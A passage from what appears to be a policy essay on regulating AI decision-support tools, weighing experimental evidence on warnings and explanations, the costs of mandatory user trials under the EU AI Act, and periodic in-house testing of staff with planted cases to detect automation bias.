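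The experiments give this proposal some support, because they show that a regulator can't tell from a description of a system whether a safeguard will work. The same general warning roughly halved the number of times people followed bad advice in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, but made almost no difference in the next. Explanations helped dermatologists but made the public more vulnerable to errors.

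But trials are expensive, and a system could pass a short one even if its users would stop checking it after six months. The staggered trials that could measure lasting change may need hundreds or thousands of people. Trial results might not apply after the developer updates the model, or in an office where staff have half as much time per case. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) already considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Compulsory trials would add to those requirements and could delay systems that make decisions more accurate.

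These objections apply more to a single large trial before sale than to testing in general. Organisations could test their own staff at intervals, using planted cases with known answers. Some cases would come with wrong advice, to show whether people catch errors, and others with no advice, to show whether their own judgement has shifted. This would be much cheaper than a trial and would reflect real working conditions. Without a comparison group, it couldn't prove that the model had caused a shift, but the results could give an employer reason to investigate before using the same people's decisions to train another model.
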